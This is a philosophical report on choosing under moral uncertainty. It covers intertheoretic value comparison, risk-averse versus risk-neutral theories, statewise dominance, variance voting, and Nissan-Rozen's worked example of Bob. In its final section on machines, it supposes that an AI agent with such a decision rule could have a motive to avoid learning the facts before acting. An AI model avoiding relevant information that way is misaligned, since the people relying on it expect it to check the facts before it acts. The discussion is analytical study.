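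Sepielli objects that this way of defining comparisons assumes that one should maximize expected value. Riedener replies that the definition adds little to the three conditions. Given them, it excludes only the possibility that some theory always counts for more than its credence and its values warrant.

The conditions also rule out My Favourite Theory, which violates the Pareto Condition because it ignores the other theories when the favourite ranks two options equally. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, shows that using the Pareto Condition to break such ties violates Continuity instead.

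Independence rules out the weak form of hedging, at least where it involves a fixed aversion to moral risk. In Riedener's example, two risk-neutral theories are equally credible. One values outcome x at 0 and outcome y at 30, and the other values x at 31 and y at 0. A hedger who takes square roots before averaging over the theories slightly prefers x to y, by about 2.78 to 2.74. But he values a coin toss between them at about 3.9, since the theories value the toss at 15 and 15.5. He therefore prefers the toss to x, although the toss can only give him x or something he likes less. If we improve the certain x very slightly, he still prefers the toss and so violates statewise dominance too, even though neither theory is risk-averse.

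Riedener counts Nissan-Rozen among the sceptics about comparisons between theories and answers him in a footnote. He takes Nissan-Rozen to argue that if value is VNM utility, such comparisons are impossible, because each theory's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Riedener agrees that a theory's own ranking can't fix the exchange rate, but thinks that facts about m-value can. He doesn't discuss Bob's case in the footnote.

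### Does the theorem cover Bob?

Riedener says explicitly that his theorem applies only to uncertainty among theories that obey the VNM axioms. Whether T₁ obeys them depends on which method it uses.

If T₁ averages square roots, its ranking of gambles obeys all the axioms. Riedener considers a theory of this form and says that his definition of value rules out the theory's own description. On that definition, two improvements that count equally in gambles are equal in value, so C was worth 0.55 all along and Bob's conflict never arises. Riedener offers this as a useful way to define value and admits that others are possible. Someone who already has a measure of value, such as welfare, has no obvious reason to accept his definition.

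If T₁ follows Buchak's rule, the theorem doesn't apply. T₁ then ranks C, at 0.3, above a gamble with a 54% chance of A and B otherwise, at 0.54² or about 0.29. Now suppose a coin toss gives Bob A on heads and whichever of these two options he has picked on tails. If he picked C, his prospect is worth 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.7 = 0.475. If he picked the gamble, he has a 77% chance of A overall, worth 0.77² or about 0.59. T₁ now ranks the gamble above C, which violates Independence. No VNM scale fits such a theory, and the figure of 0.55 for C is accurate only for comparing C with gambles between A and B.

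Riedener thinks many apparent violations of Independence disappear if outcomes include the risks people ran to reach them. In Bob's case, a hall restored after a gamble would then be a worse outcome on T₁ than a hall restored without one. Suppose the gamble lowers the outcome's value on T₁ by 0.25 whichever way it turns out. Then l is worth 0.75 on T₁ and 0 on T₂ in one state, and −0.25 on T₁ and 1 on T₂ in the other, which averages 0.375 in each state. Since c is worth 0.45, it is better in both states, and statewise dominance no longer favours l.

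That works if T₁ implies that gambling makes the result worse. But a theory can be risk-averse without implying that a restored hall is any worse because it might have been a restored wetland. Riedener accepts that some theories violate Independence in this way. He finds them rare and comparatively implausible, but thinks they deserve some credence, and that people who give them any needn't obey the VNM axioms. The theorem doesn't support the Pareto Condition for such theories, so the condition needs a separate defence.

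### Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection

The Pareto Condition is controversial when applied to people. Riedener takes the most important objection from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2013). Suppose Antonio and Leonore can each have 20 units of good for certain, or can enter a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10, with equal chances. Each expects 20.5 from the lottery, so the lottery is better for both. But an egalitarian may think that 20 each is better than 31 and 10, whoever gets the 31. She knows in advance that she would prefer the equal distribution once she saw the result, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should prefer it now, even though the Pareto Condition for people favours the lottery.

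Riedener doesn't decide whether the objection succeeds there, but he argues that nothing similar threatens the condition for moral theories. If two equally credible theories replace Antonio and Leonore, the choice might be between an option worth 20 on both theories and an option worth 31 on one and 10 on the other. A cautious hedger may well choose the first, but this doesn't violate the condition, since the theories disagree about which option is better.

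A hedger would violate this principle only if she were cautious about the values of final outcomes, and not just about the value each theory gives the whole option. Riedener finds this very implausible because such caution would affect her choices even when she had no moral doubts. Suppose she is certain of a risk-neutral theory and has to choose between a sure 20 and an even chance of 31 or 10. She is certain that the gamble is better, since its expected value is 20.5, but her caution leads her to rank the sure 20 higher.

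The same test counts against the ex post version of expected value. Suppose Bob becomes certain of T₁. The ex post version still averages the values of the outcomes, so it values l at 0.5 and c at 0.3. But T₁ values c at 0.3 and l at only 0.25, so if Bob followed the ex post version, he would go against the only moral theory he believes.

However, Nissan-Rozen needs only statewise dominance, not the ex post version, and the assumption that Bob hedges by expected value once he knows the facts. Someone certain of T₁ would prefer different acts in the two states, so statewise dominance has no bearing on her choice. With Nissan-Rozen's numbers, statewise dominance favours l only while Bob's credence in T₁ is between about 46% and 57%.

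A rule can pass Riedener's test and still obey statewise dominance. Under one such rule, Bob first averages the theories' values within each state. He then evaluates the resulting gamble using each theory's attitude to risk, and averages those evaluations. If his credence is evenly split, l is a sure 0.5 and beats c, which is worth 0.45. If he is certain of T₁, l is a gamble between 1 and 0, worth 0.25, and c is better at 0.3. So Riedener's point about certainty defeats the argument that Bob should choose l because he should apply his own risk-neutrality to the values of the outcomes, but it doesn't defeat the argument from statewise dominance.

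Riedener could not find a parallel to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection, but Bob's case looks like one. Both theories favour c, just as both people in their case favour the lottery, yet l is better by Bob's own judgement whatever the foundation chose. Riedener misses the parallel because he assumes that each theory is risk-neutral about value.

The egalitarian's case differs from Bob's in a way that supports moral dominance. She has something to weigh against the interests of Antonio and Leonore, because she values equality in addition to how well each of them does, whereas Bob has nothing comparable. He is attracted to l because it guarantees him 0.5 after averaging over the theories, but that guarantee has no value according to either theory. If morality is what he cares about, and every moral view he takes seriously favours c, it is hard to see what moral reason he has left for choosing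 l.

So if a hedger keeps comparisons between theories and has to drop one of the principles, statewise dominance looks like the better one to drop. She also loses less than it first appears, because a hedger who treats moral and descriptive uncertainty alike should compare acts world by world, and l is better than c in only two of the four worlds. By choosing c she gives up a form of the sure-thing principle, as Buchak does, but she never picks an act that is worse in every world. Her choice still has the drawback that she will predictably change her mind once she learns the facts.

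## Can values be compared across moral theories, and how can a person or an AI system choose if not?

Nissan-Rozen prefers to resolve Bob's conflict by denying that amounts of value can be compared across moral theories. But if such comparisons are meaningful for some theories, the same conflict might arise between them, and this denial would not resolve it.

### Clara's theories

Christian Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that she should bring about the best consequences and that pleasure is good in itself. She is unsure only whether other things, such as beauty, are good in themselves too. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon. On the theory that values both goods, some amount of beauty is worth exactly one hedon, and Tarsney calls that amount an aestheton. If p is Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory, the expected value of an option O is:

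EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

If p is 0.4, an evening that offers 10 hedons and no beauty is worth 10, and one that offers 7 hedons and 6 aesthetons is worth 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.6. Clara doesn't need a neutral scale to work this out, because her theories give pleasure the same value.

The method also works for some theories that have no values in common. A pleasure-only theory and a knowledge-only theory become comparable if Clara has some credence in a third theory that values both. Other comparisons are only rough. Suppose someone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the welfare of people below some threshold. She may not know whether the second theory raises the value of their welfare or lowers the value of everyone else's. Even so, their welfare plausibly counts for between one and two times as much on the second theory as on utilitarianism,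 and that range is enough to decide many cases.

Tarsney concedes that comparable theories may be rare. Even a hedon might be worth different amounts on Clara's two theories if she accepts one only on the assumption that value is objective, and the other only on the assumption that it depends on what people care about. But his argument requires only a few cases in which theories can be compared. Some people find patriotic and family duties impossible to compare, but nobody concludes from this that investors should stop maximizing expected returns.

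He calls a group of theories that can be compared in this way a comparability class. He thinks the theories in such a class belong together because they share content, particularly a procedure for dealing with factual uncertainty. Bob's theories don't share such a procedure, since T₁ is risk-averse and T₂ is risk-neutral.

### A cautious Clara

Nissan-Rozen's conflict does not arise between theories that differ only in their attitude to risk. The theories must also disagree about how good the outcomes are. If two theories assign the same value to every outcome, a hedger who knows the facts assigns that value too. An act that she prefers in every state is then better in every state on both theories, and each theory will rank it higher overall as long as the theory respects statewise dominance.

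Clara's theories do disagree about that, and a small change puts her in Bob's position. (The numbers are this report's, not Tarsney's.) Suppose her pleasure-only theory is risk-averse and follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule with squared probabilities, while the theory that also values beauty is risk-neutral. Her credence is split equally between them. One act gives 3 hedons and 13 aesthetons for certain. The other gives 10 hedons if a coin lands heads and 20 aesthetons if it lands tails.

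| | Certain act | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, pleasure only | 3 | 2.5 |
| Risk-neutral, pleasure and beauty | 16 | 15 |
| Clara's value if she knows it is heads | 9.5 | 10 |
| Clara's value if she knows it is tails | 9.5 | 10 |

Both theories favour the certain act, yet Clara would prefer the coin toss if she knew how it had landed, whether heads or tails. She can't avoid this conflict by denying that the theories are comparable, at least if they agree about what a hedon is worth. Nissan-Rozen could reply that theories with different attitudes to gambles never really agree about this. But that reply would be hard to reconcile with his own case, which treats value as separate from how a theory ranks gambles.

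This suggests that the conflict is less about comparing values than about how to combine them. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) treats these as separate problems, because even when two theories share a scale, we still need a way to combine them into one ranking.

### A scale for all theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) offer a more ambitious defence in *Moral Uncertainty*. They call Nissan-Rozen's point about arbitrary units of value the "arbitrary unit argument", and answer that it would also rule out comparisons that seem possible. Take two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals, at half the value of humans. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both. Adding 800 animals leaves it at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. It would be strange if nobody could say whether the two theories agree about the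 value of the humans.

They think the argument wrongly treats a theory as nothing more than its ranking of acts and gambles. Suppose a woman who has always valued her friends' welfare above that of strangers comes to believe that everyone's counts equally. She might decide that friendship adds no value, or that she stands in something like friendship to everybody. Both views give the same ranking, but on the second, strangers matter more than she had thought, and more is at stake in every choice.

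MacAskill and colleagues use an idea from the metaphysics of mass to explain what makes such comparisons true. Some philosophers hold that an object's mass is a property it has in itself, so everything in the universe could have been twice as massive with the ratios between masses unchanged. If choiceworthiness is a property of this kind, an option can have more of it if one theory is true than if another is.

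This requires a fairly robust moral realism, and they accept that theories resting on a different view of what value is may remain incomparable. It also gives little guidance on finding an exchange rate. They recommend treating each possible rate as belonging to a different version of the theory, and using ordinary moral reasoning to divide one's credence among the versions. This doesn't solve Bob's problem. If he thinks a unit on T₂ is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5 units on T₁, the average is 1, so his totals are the same as before and the conflict returns.

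### Do they answer Nissan-Rozen?

MacAskill and colleagues reply to Nissan-Rozen's counterexample in a footnote. They write that anyone who is unsure how risk-averse morality requires her to be should not find Standard Dominance plausible, and that without that principle the argument "has no bite". Giving up Standard Dominance also looked like the better option when the two dominance principles were compared, but they don't explain in the footnote why Bob should be content to choose an act that he knows he will regret.

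A later chapter points the other way, discussing a problem raised by Tarsney about people who are unsure of both the facts and morality. Suppose an agent has 4/9 of her credence in a theory that values options A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. The rest is in a second theory, which gives the same values in one state of the world (credence 2/9) and the reverse in another (credence 3/9). The second theory's expected values are therefore 8, 10 and 12. If she rescales the theories so that their values are equally spread out, C wins, because she has more credence in the second theory. Suppose she then rules out the state in which the second theory favoured A. Her credence in the first theory rises to 4/7 and A wins, even though she has only ruled out a possibility in which A was the best option.

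To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest taking a single expectation over moral and descriptive possibilities together. They admit that this overrides any theory that rejects expected value, and justify it by treating attitudes to risk as a matter of rationality instead of morality. In Bob's case, this is the ex post version of expected value, which favours l. Without its caution, T₁ also ranks l above c, so moral dominance no longer favours c.

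Either reply would remove the conflict, but it is hard to accept both. The footnote relies on uncertainty about how cautious morality requires us to be, whereas under the later suggestion, caution is not part of morality.

### Two challenges to the usual framework

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, presents impossibility results that also threaten hedging. He argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also argues that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. This includes rules that avoid comparisons, so his results do not simply vindicate Nissan-Rozen. Tarsney's modest defence may survive, since a problem for moral theories in general need not affect someone like Clara, who takes only a few similar ones seriously.

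Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the expected-value formula but replaces the value a theory assigns to an option with how much the agent would want that option if the theory were true. All the numbers then measure the strength of one person's desires, so there are no separate scales to align. The method also covers theories that assign no amounts of value, such as the Ten Commandments.

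In Makins's example, a lottery winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory that values giving to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to family at 10, and 60% credence in a theory that values them at 40 and 60. Expected choiceworthiness favours the charity, by 424 to 40. But the winner might not care 100 times as much about the charity even if the impartial theory were true. If she would want the two gifts with strengths of 80 and 40 on the impartial theory, and 40 and 80 on the other, then the expected strength of her desire is 64 for giving to family and 56 for giving to the charity. Makins thinks that giving to family may leave her open to moral criticism, but that it would not be instrumentally irrational, which would mean failing to pursue her own ends effectively.

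Makins's proposal changes the subject, because moral hedging was meant to guide people who want to do what is right. Such a person may want her desires to match how much is really at stake, and to adjust them she needs the comparisons that Makins hoped to do without. The proposal also doesn't settle Bob's case. If his desires happen to match the original numbers, including T₁'s caution, he faces the same conflict, and incomparable scales can no longer explain it.

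### Choosing without comparisons

Under My Favourite Theory, Bob never faces the conflict, because he chooses as if he were certain of the theory he finds most credible. As MacAskill and Ord argued, the rule's weakness is that its recommendations depend on how finely one divides theories. For cases where values can't be compared across some theories, Tarsney suggests a coarser version, in which one hedges within each class of comparable theories and then follows the class with the most credence. Common-sense morality would then no longer be passed over for utilitarianism merely because it has many versions. But hedging within a class brings back the conflict if, as with the cautious Clara, the class can include theories with different attitudes to risk.

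In *Doing the Best One Can* (2012), Nissan-Rozen proposes using lotteries. The simplest lottery rule would be to pick a theory at random, with chances equal to one's credences, and do what it ranks highest. This needs no exchange rate. But suppose Bob can choose any of his four acts, including paying for the concert hall himself (a) or the wetland himself (b). T₁ ranks a highest and T₂ ranks b highest, so the lottery gives him an even chance of restoring one or the other. This is the same gamble as l, which both theories rank below c. A workable rule would first have to exclude any lottery that every theory ranks below some available act.

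MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance voting, which rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. It then maximizes expected value. The aim is to give theories with equal credence equal influence, not to discover how their values really compare. Here is the result for Bob's four acts, with each act weighted equally and each theory's values scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This calculation is not taken from the literature.

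| Act | Original values on T₁ and T₂ | Rescaled T₁ | Rescaled T₂ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 and 0 | 1.65 | −1.47 | 0.09 |
| b | 0 and 1 | −1.04 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| c | 0.3 and 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| l | 0.25 and 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.22 |

Both theories rank c above l, and so does variance voting. But l has the same outcome as a if the foundation chose the hall and the same outcome as b if it chose the wetland, and both a and b rank above c. The conflict therefore remains, even if Bob recalculates the variances after the announcement. Variance voting makes a unit on T₂ count for about 1.04 units on T₁, well inside the range that produces the conflict. Bob can believe that the theories are incomparable and still face the conflict, because his decision rule requires an exchange rate between them and sets one.

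With these four acts, the conflict doesn't affect what Bob does, since he would choose b. If only c and l are available, the conflict disappears, because he prefers c beforehand and is indifferent after either announcement. But it returns if we add a third act that he would never consider, worth −10 on both theories, because he then chooses c beforehand and l after either announcement.

Tarsney objects similarly to variance voting. Two theories may disagree slightly about which of two good options is better, while one of them also assigns −10,000 to a terrible option that both reject. That extreme value increases that theory's variance, so rescaling shrinks the difference it assigns between the good options, and the other theory's preference wins.

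### Moral uncertainty in machines

Programmers who want a machine to take several moral theories into account face the same choice of rule. In *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained simple agents on simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means harming one. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize a numerical reward, and they gave each moral theory its own reward function. They saw no generally accepted way to compare these functions, so they tried two voting methods, one adapted from variance voting. Dividing credence among theories helped curb the extreme behaviour that can come from following just one, but finding a principled trade-off between incomparable rewards remained a problem.

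Nissan-Rozen's argument is about rational people, so applying it to machines is an inference. A standard reinforcement learner maximizes expected total reward, which makes every theory risk-neutral. If the weights on the theories also stay fixed, Bob's conflict can't arise. It can arise if a designer includes a risk-averse theory or rescales the theories whenever the available options change.

Like Bob, such a machine could have a motive to avoid learning the facts, which would be a bad trait in a system that people expect to check them before it acts. Following a single risk-neutral theory would remove that motive, but the machine would then ignore what is at stake under all the other theories.
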